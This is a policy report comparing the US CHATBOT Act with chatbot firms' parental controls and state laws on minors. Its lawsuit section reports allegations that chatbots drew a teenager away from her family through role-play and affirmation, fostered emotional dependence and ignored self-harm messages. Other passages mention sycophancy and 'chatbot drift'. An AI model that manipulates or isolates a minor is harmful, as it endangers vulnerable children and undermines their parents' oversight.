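# The CHATBOT Act compared with chatbot companies' parental controls and state laws protecting minors

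## Why lawmakers turned to children's use of chatbots

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is a U.S. Senate bill that would give parents control over their children's AI chatbot accounts and require a parent's permission before a teenager could open one. Its full title is the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 28 April 2026 with Republican John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. The committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026. Some chatbot companies already offer parental controls, and some states have passed laws on chatbots and minors, so much of the argument over the bill is about what it would add.

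Cruz's stated reason was that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", Mollenkamp reported in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill* when the senators announced the bill. Evidence on this comes from surveys of what children do with chatbots and from lawsuits by parents whose children died.

### Assistants and companions

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, handle many tasks, from explaining a chemistry problem to drafting an email. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, are meant mainly to provide a relationship. The user talks to a character with a name and a personality, and may come to treat it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner.

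Companion chatbots are easier to tell apart from general-purpose ones as products than by how people use them. A teenager can confide in ChatGPT about a break-up, and a Character.AI user can ask for help with algebra. Anyone counting companion users, or writing a law about them, has to decide whether to define them by the product or by how they use it, and that choice greatly changes the count.

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

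The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% had used a chatbot and about three in ten did so daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Character.AI, the only dedicated companion service among the six products in the questionnaire, was used by 9%. Among teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year, 14% had used it, twice the share in richer households.

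Most of this use is mundane. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

The best-known statistic in the debate is a poor guide to how many teenagers use companion apps. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers had used a companion, and over half used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for a ban on companions for minors. Its sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, surveyed in April and May 2025, was respectable, but its definition of a companion was broad. The questionnaire described companions as "digital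 friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that the category included tools like ChatGPT. Michael Robb, one of the researchers, raised the possibility to Education Week (2025) that some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. A narrower figure from the same survey is more useful. About a third of teenagers had used these products for social interaction or relationships, which included role-play, romance, friendship, emotional support and practising conversation.

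Later surveys that ask broad questions get roughly similar results. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot. Among those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all the children surveyed. Only 5% of the whole sample would turn to a chatbot first with such a problem. The highest estimate comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, which surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A year's growth in use may explain some of the difference from Pew's 12%, but the wording probably explains more, since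 a question about stress also covers cases like the 15-year-old who told NPR he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test.

Wording alone can change an estimate greatly. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied an automated classifier to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. The study did not sort the conversations by age, so neither percentage describes teenagers, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any single headline number. A fair reading of the surveys is that by late 2025 about six in ten American teenagers had used a general-purpose assistant, roughly one in ten had used the leading companion app, and somewhere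 between an eighth and a third had turned to either kind of chatbot for company or comfort.

The evidence is more consistent on Cruz's point about parents. About half of the parents in Pew's survey thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers reported doing so. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult. About two-fifths of the weighted sample were 18 or over, so the figures do not describe minors alone. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only a third of that group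 told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

Surveys are poorly suited to showing whether chatbots make children unwell. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never. The JED Foundation found worse mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, among students who turned to AI in distress. Both organisations caution that this may be because unhappy children are more likely to seek out a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest an effect in both directions. The claim of grave harm reached Congress from sources other than these surveys.

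### The lawsuits

On 16 September 2025, several parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that they blamed chatbots for harm to their children. One was Megan Garcia, who said she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, she blamed the company behind Character.AI for the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) recounts that Sewell spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia testified that she had believed he was using "something like a video game".

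*Montoya v. Character Technologies* concerns Juliana Peralta, who was 13. Her family alleges that she became intensely dependent on a chatbot called "Hero", that it used role-play and affirmation to draw her away from her family, and that the service gave her parents no way to oversee her use. She died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after creating her account.

The suit against OpenAI differs because it concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm as he sent them, some with more than 90% confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted his parents. The family also alleges that before OpenAI released the model Adam used, it removed a feature that automatically ended such sessions. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis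 resources more than 100 times, but the family says those redirections were easy to get around by design.

The suits allege both that parents could not see what was going on and that the company could see and did nothing. These complaints call for different remedies, and a law that lets parents read conversations answers the first much better than the second.

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle her lawsuit with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The agreement covered several families and was "in principle", according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported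 that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time, and that the terms were not immediately available. Juliana Peralta's mother lives in Colorado, which suggests but does not prove that *Montoya* was one of those cases.

A settlement ends a dispute without a finding on the facts. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these three deaths, or whether its maker is legally responsible for what it tells a child. Courts also have not resolved how Section 230 applies. This provision of a 1996 statute shields online services from liability for what their users post. Nhando considers it plausible that the shield does not cover a chatbot's replies, because the company's own system produces them.

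More lawsuits have been filed since the committee vote. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states announced coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five more complaints from private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families in such cases, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

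### A federal consent rule that stops at 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) already requires some online services to obtain *verifiable parental consent* before collecting a child's personal information. It covers services aimed at children under 13, along with other services whose operators actually know that a particular user is under 13. These services must use a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the parent, such as a signed form, a card payment, a video call or a check of an identity document, rather than a box that anyone could tick.

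The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, writes the rules under COPPA and can seek civil penalties from companies that break them. It can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices affecting customers of any age. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA, but parents cannot, because the statute has no private right of action, which would let injured people sue.

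COPPA regulates the data companies collect from children. A parent can ask to see that data, have it deleted and refuse further collection, but the law does not limit what a chatbot may say to a child or how long they may talk. It covers only children under 13, and no federal rule requires a parent's consent after that age. Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were all 13 or older, so COPPA did not require companies to get their parents' consent.

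The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the rule is easy to avoid. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 young people, puts use at 36% among 9-year-olds and 55% among 11-year-olds.

Closing that gap requires *age assurance*, which is any method of establishing how old a user is. Asking for a birth date is easy and collects little data, but a child can lie. A company can instead estimate age from a user's behaviour or a photograph of their face, though mistakes are most likely for users close to the age cut-off. Identity documents are more reliable, but adults then have to produce them too, and Mollenkamp notes that privacy advocates fear companies would keep copies of driving licences or face scans. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography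 sites in 2025 but has not fully tested such a requirement elsewhere. Legislators can avoid the problem by limiting a company's duties to users it knows are minors, but they then have to define what counts as knowing.

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it does with the federal minimum wage, which many states exceed. It can also override only the state rules that conflict with the federal one, which lawyers call conflict preemption, or displace all state law on a subject. The wording of one clause in a federal bill could therefore decide whether a state's existing chatbot law survives.

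Companies, parents, states and Congress can each set rules for a minor's use of a chatbot. A company can change its product for every user at once, but it can also reverse the change, as the Raine family alleges OpenAI did with a safeguard. Parents can set limits at home if they know about the account and the company provides the tools. States can impose duties on companies that serve their residents, to the extent federal law allows. Congress can regulate companies nationwide and decide how much states may regulate them.

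## The case for parental control by federal law

The sponsors of the CHATBOT Act want minors to be able to use chatbots on terms their parents set. In the Senate Commerce Committee's April 2026 announcement, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, they accept that chatbots can support a child's learning, research and creativity. They object to products that expose minors to inappropriate content or use rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep adolescents talking. The bill would require companies to build supervision tools and let parents decide how to use them.

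### What the sponsors argue

The four senators agree on the remedy more than on the problem. Cruz is concerned that powerful systems have entered children's lives without their parents' knowledge, and he thinks a chatbot can help a child's education once parents are back in control. Schatz is more worried about the chatbots themselves. He cited reports that they had encouraged children to hurt themselves, and said they were replacing real relationships for some children. Curtis wanted limits on manipulative design. Schiff, of California, spoke of self-harm, emotional dependency, violence and exploitation, and called the bill a first step.

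The most specific version of the argument is in the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the bill, *CHATBOT Act*. The sponsors contend that the dangers can worsen in long conversations, and that some companies use rewards, nudges and notifications to prolong them. Long conversations also raise the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot's replies stray from the behaviour its developer intended. If that is right, a time limit both rations a child's screen time and ends the conversation before the chatbot becomes less safe. The sponsors also mention developmental risks, such as weaker memory and trouble telling human relationships from artificial ones, but name no studies for either.

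Committee staff also wanted a bill that would survive a First Amendment challenge, since many state laws on children's online safety have failed on free-speech grounds, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. That aim probably explains why the introduced text covers accounts, settings and data but not what a chatbot may say to a minor. Staff said they expected to make changes to the bill, which AI companies had already seen.

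The sponsors offered little argument for a federal law in particular. The best one they could make is that COPPA's consent rule stops at 13. The bill would require the same kind of consent for teenagers up to 17, and would extend parental control beyond data to how long a minor uses a chatbot and which features are switched on. Such a rule would have mattered most in a case like that of Megan Garcia, who did not know what her son was using. Under the bill, a company that knew his age would have had to contact her before he could open an account.

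The April announcement lists 23 supporting groups, many of which seldom campaign together. They include the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union; the American Counseling Association; the conservative Concerned Women for America Legislative Action Committee; and Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safeguards. The committee's August list had 18 names, all from the April list. The five missing groups included the Abundance Institute and the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention. The committee gave no reason for the shorter list, and it linked to a fuller set of supporting statements both times, so a missing name is weak evidence that a group had withdrawn its support.

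### Which services and users the bill covers

As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *CHATBOT Act* (2026) applies to any public-facing website, online service or app whose primary function is to provide an AI chatbot. It defines a chatbot as an AI system that accepts open-ended input, holds an interactive conversation and gives unscripted replies. The definition excludes systems that serve only a narrow purpose, such as customer service, business operations, analysis of source material, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes educational products that mainly provide information or instruction for building a skill or body of knowledge.

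This definition covers both general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots, so regulators could apply it without deciding whether a product is a companion. They would still have to identify a service's primary function, which is harder when a company builds a chatbot into a larger product.

A "user" is someone who registers an account or creates a profile. This definition matters more for teenagers than for children, because the consent rule for teenagers applies only when one of them tries to create an account. A teenager who uses a chatbot without signing in doesn't trigger it. But a company that knows a person is under 13 may not let that person use the chatbot at all without a family account.

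### How a minor would get an account

Children can use a chatbot only through a family account. Section 3 requires the child to create that account, which is odd because section 5 gives the parent control over it. Section 3 also does not require verifiable parental consent, although the sponsors' one-page summary describes such consent as a condition for any minor's account. Because the bill leaves COPPA in force, COPPA would usually require that consent for children, at least where the company actually knows the child's age.

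Before a teen can have an account, the company must directly notify a parent that the teen has tried to open one, and then obtain verifiable parental consent as COPPA defines it. When seeking consent, the company must also offer the parent a family account. The parent can refuse, consent to an ordinary account, or consent and supervise the teen through a family account.

A company meets these duties if it makes the reasonable efforts that COPPA already requires, taking available technology into account. The bill does not require the company to ask for government identification, either to verify that an adult is the teen's parent or to record consent. If a parent later withdraws consent, the company must suspend, delete or otherwise disable the account.

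The bill would also require a company to close any account that exists on the day the law takes effect if the company knows the holder is a child without a family account or a teen without a parent's consent. Many accounts could be closed, given how many teenagers already use chatbots.

When a company closes an account, it must immediately delete the personal data it collected. But for 90 days afterwards, the minor or parent can ask for a copy of that data, both in a readable form and in one that other software can process. The Act makes the duty to delete subject to the right to a copy, which implies, but does not explicitly state, that the company should keep the data for the 90 days. The company may also keep a record of the closure and the minimum information it needs to show that it complied.

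### What parents could control

Section 5 of the U.S. Senate text lists the controls that come with a family account. If a parent consents but does not open a family account, the teen gets only the settings in section 5(a)(1), which the company must lock at their default.

| Feature | With a family account | Teen without a family account |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent using the chatbot | Parent sets a limit | Locked |
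| Rewards or badges for frequent or long use | Parent can disable them | Locked |
| Notifications and push alerts | Parent can disable them | Locked |
| Payments made while using the chatbot | Parent can disable them | Locked |
| Messages the chatbot sends unprompted | Parent can disable them | Locked |
| Labels stating that the chatbot is AI | Parent can require them and choose how often they appear | Locked |
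| Memory of past messages and personal data | Parent sets how long the chatbot can use them | No control |
| Full record of conversations and activity | Parent can read it and use tools to analyse it | No access |
| Alerts when the minor tries to get round a setting | Parent receives them | No alerts |

Every control defaults to the "most protective" option. Parents can relax it through a family account, and locked settings stay in place until they open one. A parent who is happy for a 17-year-old to receive notifications from a study assistant would therefore need a family account, which would also give the parent access to everything the teenager writes. The introduced text makes no exception for older teens or sensitive subjects.

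For most features, the most protective option is obvious. Rewards, notifications, payments and unprompted messages would be off, and AI labels would be on, each staying on the screen until the user dismissed it or left the chatbot. Time limits are harder because the bill doesn't specify a number of minutes. The sponsors cannot intend the most literal reading, a limit of zero, because a parent's consent would then produce an account that the teenager could not use. The bill as introduced also doesn't direct the FTC to write a rule setting the limit. Each company would presumably choose its own and find out later whether the FTC or a court considered it protective enough.

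A chatbot can draw on earlier messages and stored personal details when it composes a reply. The memory control would let a parent choose how many inputs, or what period of time, the chatbot could draw on before the company had to delete those inputs from that memory. Companies would also have to offer parents several preset levels that balance protecting the minor against keeping the chatbot effective.

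The time and memory limits are the part of the bill that follows most directly from the sponsors' worry about drift, but also the part where their case is least consistent. They say in the one-page summary that these limits would not affect a chatbot's functionality. If that were true, the preset levels would have no trade-off to balance. Teens without a family account would also get no memory limit, although drift would presumably affect their conversations just as much. They would have to rely on the locked time limit, whose length nobody has specified.

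A parent would receive an alert about an attempt to bypass or disable one of the section 5(a)(1) settings, such as a time limit, but not about a conversation on suicide. To find such a conversation, the parent would have to look through the record or use the company's analysis tools. In a case like Adam Raine's, the bill as introduced would have given the parents a way to discover messages about self-harm, but it would not have required the company to act on them.

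The CHATBOT Act would require companies to give parents clear information on each control and on how to manage a family account before they open one. Companies would also have to give minors and parents an easy way to report violations of the controls and to contact the company about a minor's use of the chatbot.

### Advertising and the question of age

Section 6 bans companies from using the personal data of a known minor for targeted advertising, so a company could not build a profile from a teenager's past conversations and use it to sell advertising. Minors could still see advertisements. A company could base an advertisement on the user's most recent prompt, so a teenager who asked about running shoes could see an advertisement for them. It could also show the same advertisement to everyone on its service, or use the user's age, but no other personal information, to choose one suitable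 for minors.

Nearly all of these duties depend on the company knowing that someone is a minor. The bill counts both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The FTC or a state attorney general would consider all the circumstances, including whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known. Suppose a user gives an adult's birth date but often mentions seventh-grade homework and asks what to wear to a middle-school dance. The company might escape a test of actual knowledge by pointing to the birth date, but it would have more trouble under the bill's broader standard.

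Under Section 7, however, no company has to verify age, restrict access by age, or collect information about age that it does not already collect in the ordinary course of business. If a company chooses to collect personal data to comply, it may use the data only for that purpose and may not keep it longer than necessary. Adults therefore do not face a compulsory identity check, but a minor who lies about their age and gives no sign of it in conversation stays outside the family account, the consent rule and the advertising ban. A cautious company might verify ages anyway, since it cannot be sure in advance what a reasonable person would have inferred about a user's age.

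### Enforcement and studies

The FTC would enforce the entire bill as introduced. A breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which allows the agency to seek civil penalties. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents for an injunction, damages or restitution, but only over practices that violate section 3 or 4. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the FTC could intervene. While an FTC case was pending, no state could sue the same defendant for the same violation. The bill does not give parents a right to sue.

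The limit on state suits is less severe than it first appears. Section 3 requires a family account "that meets the requirements described in section 5", so a state could argue that an account without a working time limit violates section 3 itself. States can also enforce section 4, which contains the locked defaults for teens. They would have to leave enforcement of the advertising ban in section 6 to the FTC. Section 9 displaces only state rules that conflict with the bill.

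The sponsors also want research, which suggests that they consider parts of their own argument unproven. The National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect minors' relationships and social needs. Its questions would include how companionship affects mental health, how common sycophantic or excessively affirming replies are, and how design contributes to both. The deadlines need correcting, because the agency would have two years from enactment to conduct the study but would have to report the findings to Congress within one.

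The law would take effect one year after enactment, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report within two years after that. It would examine how many parents had adopted family accounts, how well companies had complied and how effective each control had been. It would also analyse drift, including how many inputs or how much time it takes for a chatbot to depart from its intended behaviour, and recommend memory settings to parents. This evidence would be valuable, but it would arrive long after companies had set their defaults, possibly as late as three years after enactment.

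### What the committee changed

On 5 August 2026, the Commerce Committee replaced the bill's original text with a substitute by Cruz, Schatz and Curtis. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records a voice vote and two further amendments, Kim 1 and Kim 2, both "as modified". Public information about the committee text comes mainly from Cruz's prepared remarks there, a separate committee release and a statement from Curtis's office. These sources agree on the main additions but differ on some important details.

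The largest change would be to give companies duties over what a chatbot says. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, they would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide. The Office of Senator John Curtis describes both duties as prohibitions. Under a prohibition, a single reply that helped a minor plan a suicide could break the law, whereas a reasonable-efforts standard would let the company defend itself by showing that it had taken sensible precautions. Cruz also spoke of reasonable efforts, so the committee text probably uses that standard. But he said companies would have to try to stop chatbots from "facilitating suicidal ideation", which is broader than materially assisting suicide.

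Companies would also have to direct suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify their parents. According to Curtis, a company must tell a parent or guardian as soon as feasible if a minor asks about committing suicide. Cruz limited this to minors with a family account. If Cruz is right, a 16-year-old whose parents had consented to an ordinary account would be referred to a crisis service, but the company would not have to alert the parents. Even so, the committee text partly addresses the complaint that a company could see a child in danger and do nothing, which the introduced text had left unanswered.

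The AI labels have changed too. The introduced text let parents adjust them as a setting, whereas Curtis's office says companies must regularly remind users that they are talking to AI. The reminders may extend to adults, since *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a survey of bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, marks the CHATBOT Act as requiring this disclosure to everyone.

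These additions came from the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), another bill by two of the same sponsors. Schiff and Curtis introduced it on 23 June 2026, eight weeks after the CHATBOT Act, as the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026) announced. It was a response to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*. Curtis thanked Cruz for including several of its ideas in the CHATBOT Act. Under the CHATBOT Act, parents still hold most of the controls, but companies have a few obligations that no parent has to activate.

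The contents of the two Kim amendments are less clear because the committee's record lists them only by number. Their author, Democratic Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, also has a chatbot bill with Republican Jon Husted, the CHAT Act 2.0. A statement from Kim's office presents the bill as a way to keep parents informed and protect children from harmful interactions. The statement indicates what interests Kim, but it is not evidence of what his amendments do.

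Much of the introduced text evidently survived. Cruz described family accounts, parental consent for teens and protective defaults. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also mentioned time limits and the power to switch off notifications and rewards. None of the three official statements mentions closing existing accounts, the knowledge standard or the limits on state suits, so any of these could have changed. The advertising ban may have moved to the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill by Democratic Senator Ed Markey that the committee approved the same day. Curtis's office says that bill bans chatbot advertising to children.

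Markey's bill also overlaps with the memory control. Its substitute limits how long a chatbot may retain a minor's personal data to 30 days by default, and parents can extend the period by verifiable consent (Casper 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*). Markey successfully opposed an amendment that would have removed the limit, warning that chatbots could build a permanent memory of what minors disclose. In the same debate, Liu reports, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose longer retention because persistent memory makes a chatbot more useful, for example in learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Cruz's argument is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that limiting memory has a drawback, contrary to the one-page summary of his own bill. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, it would have to make the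 two memory rules compatible.

### Where the bill stands

The committee describes its support for the CHATBOT Act as unanimous. It used a voice vote, so there is no list of how each member voted, but Casper confirms that nobody recorded an objection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had written to the committee before the vote to oppose the bill.

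Cruz planned to seek passage on the Senate floor and to keep negotiating with the House of Representatives, which had already passed its own package, the KIDS Act. The House vote in June was 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The KIDS Act does much less about chatbots. Gluck and Fryc list two types of chatbot provision in it, including a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. They list a disclosure rule and six other types in the CHATBOT Act.

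The House and Senate disagree mainly about the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved on the same day as the CHATBOT Act and which would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House left that duty out of its package. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, expected a showdown over it and significant hurdles for the Senate bills. If party leaders negotiate children's online safety as a single package, a dispute about platforms such as Instagram and YouTube could delay the CHATBOT Act, to which no committee member objected.

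The bill's last recorded step is the committee's vote to report it favourably with a substitute, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to their representatives about legislation. No record of a vote by the full Senate had appeared by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

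## The case for company controls

The case for relying on companies begins with their speed. A company can adjust a chatbot within weeks, whereas Congress often takes years to pass a law and may take years more to amend it. While the CHATBOT Act waited for a Senate floor vote, the companies it would regulate kept changing their products. OpenAI released a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers within two weeks of the committee's vote, and Meta extended parental supervision to its stand-alone AI app in October.

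### Why a company might do better than a statute

Character.AI is the clearest example of how quickly a company can act. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the service's main attraction, by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and then steadily less, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The deadline was 27 days after the announcement, while the CHATBOT Act would take effect a year after enactment.

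OpenAI has made smaller changes but has continued to make them. *Building towards age prediction*, published in September 2025, promised parental controls by the end of the month, and OpenAI released them on time. It then added a system for estimating users' ages in January 2026, alerts about violence in July and alerts about eating disorders in August.

Companies can also add parental controls for new chatbot features without waiting for lawmakers to amend a statute, which has to name what it regulates. By December 2026, ChatGPT's parental settings included switches for a web browser that the assistant operates by itself, code that connects to online services, and a feature that can draw on a teenager's health data. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, lists none of these among its parental controls.

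Some problems need finer adjustment than a statute can easily provide. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review its assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company is using their comments to make sure that the assistant acknowledges a teenager's feelings and doesn't end the conversation too abruptly. A law that simply forbade harmful replies could push a cautious company towards abrupt refusals.

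The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, also argues that parental controls allow for differences between children and between households, which bans and general content restrictions cannot do (Ambrose 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). A 13-year-old with a history of self-harm and a 17-year-old revising for exams do need different settings, and their parents are better placed than Congress to know what each one needs. OpenAI made the same point when it launched its controls, describing them in *Introducing parental controls* as optional and flexible so that each family could choose.

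Ambrose also objects to mandatory age checks, which would make chatbot companies collect more personal information and would inconvenience adults. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, Ambrose argues, could leave companies with a patchwork of rules that protects children poorly. Ambrose opposes laws that set time limits or ban targeted advertising, but calls the CHATBOT Act "flawed" and still praises it for letting parents set time limits. These positions on time limits are consistent if Ambrose objects to the government choosing the number of minutes.

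ITIF also supports some regulation. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a need for effective regulation, and lists conversations about suicide among the issues policymakers should address. One of the report's main proposals is for Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once per device to tell apps and websites that the user is underage. Google stresses family choice, but its *AI Literacy Hub and Digital Well-being* also accepts that good legislation can help hold companies accountable.

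The modest claim worth testing is therefore that companies are already building most of what parents need, and that a detailed statute would freeze those controls in place. Whether this is true depends on what the products do.

### What the services offer

The table sets out the position in late 2026. The companies revise these rules often.

| Service | Minors allowed | What a parent must do first | What a parent can see | When a minor talks about suicide |
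|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 and over | Nothing for the teen mode; link accounts for the controls | Settings and safety alerts | Trained reviewers may alert a linked parent |
| Character.AI | 13 and over in the US, without open-ended chat | Nothing | Activity reports | No open-ended chat; earlier, a link to a crisis line |
| Meta AI | 13 and over | Nothing for the teen defaults; turn on supervision for the rest | Up to 10 topics from the past week, and safety alerts | Refers the teen to helplines; may alert a supervising parent after review |
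| Gemini | 13 and over; younger with a supervised account | Switch it on for a child under 13 | An email when the child first uses it | Google trains it not to validate urges to self-harm |
| Claude | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | No separate rule for minors |

### ChatGPT

OpenAI has built two systems for users under 18. A teen mode applies automatically, whether or not a parent knows about the account. Parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts.

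OpenAI estimates users' ages to decide who belongs in the teen mode. It began doing so on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the European Union would follow some weeks later. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, lists some of the signals, including the general topics a person raises, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override a birth date the user has given. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may find the account in teen mode.

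An adult whom OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes for a minor can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Most adults never have to show a document, which is the main appeal of this approach to anyone who shares ITIF's worries about universal age checks.

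OpenAI admits that its age predictions are imperfect. In 2025 it planned to treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure, which inconveniences some adults but misses fewer teenagers. The system only separates users under 18 from adults, so an 11-year-old who had entered a false birth date would presumably be placed in a mode meant for teenagers.

OpenAI relaunched the teen mode on 18 August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens. It reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should also avoid romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, and implying that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers get reminders to take breaks and cues that they are talking to AI. If a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid an assignment,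 it can steer them to Study Mode, which works through the problem with questions and hints. OpenAI shows no advertisements in these accounts. It has also begun publishing test results that outsiders can examine on how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders with users under 18.

The parental controls require more of the family. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as posted on 1 December 2026, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent, which could be awkward when parents live apart. A parent who doesn't know that the account exists will probably never send an invitation, and a teenager can ignore one.

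Once the accounts are linked, the parent can turn off memory, voice mode, image generation and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models, all of which are normally on by default. The parent can also schedule "quiet hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. Quiet hours are off by default and do not cap the teenager's total time. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets a filter for sensitive content and the safety alerts, but no limit on time. The parent can turn off the filter, but OpenAI's other protections for teenagers remain.

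OpenAI does not let parents read conversations, and its support staff will not provide a transcript even after an alert. If trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm, or behaviour that may point to disordered eating, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The notice briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find help. OpenAI also tells parents if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. It introduced that alert in July 2026 and said then that it did not intend the alert to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. In December, OpenAI was still rolling out newer alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over violence.

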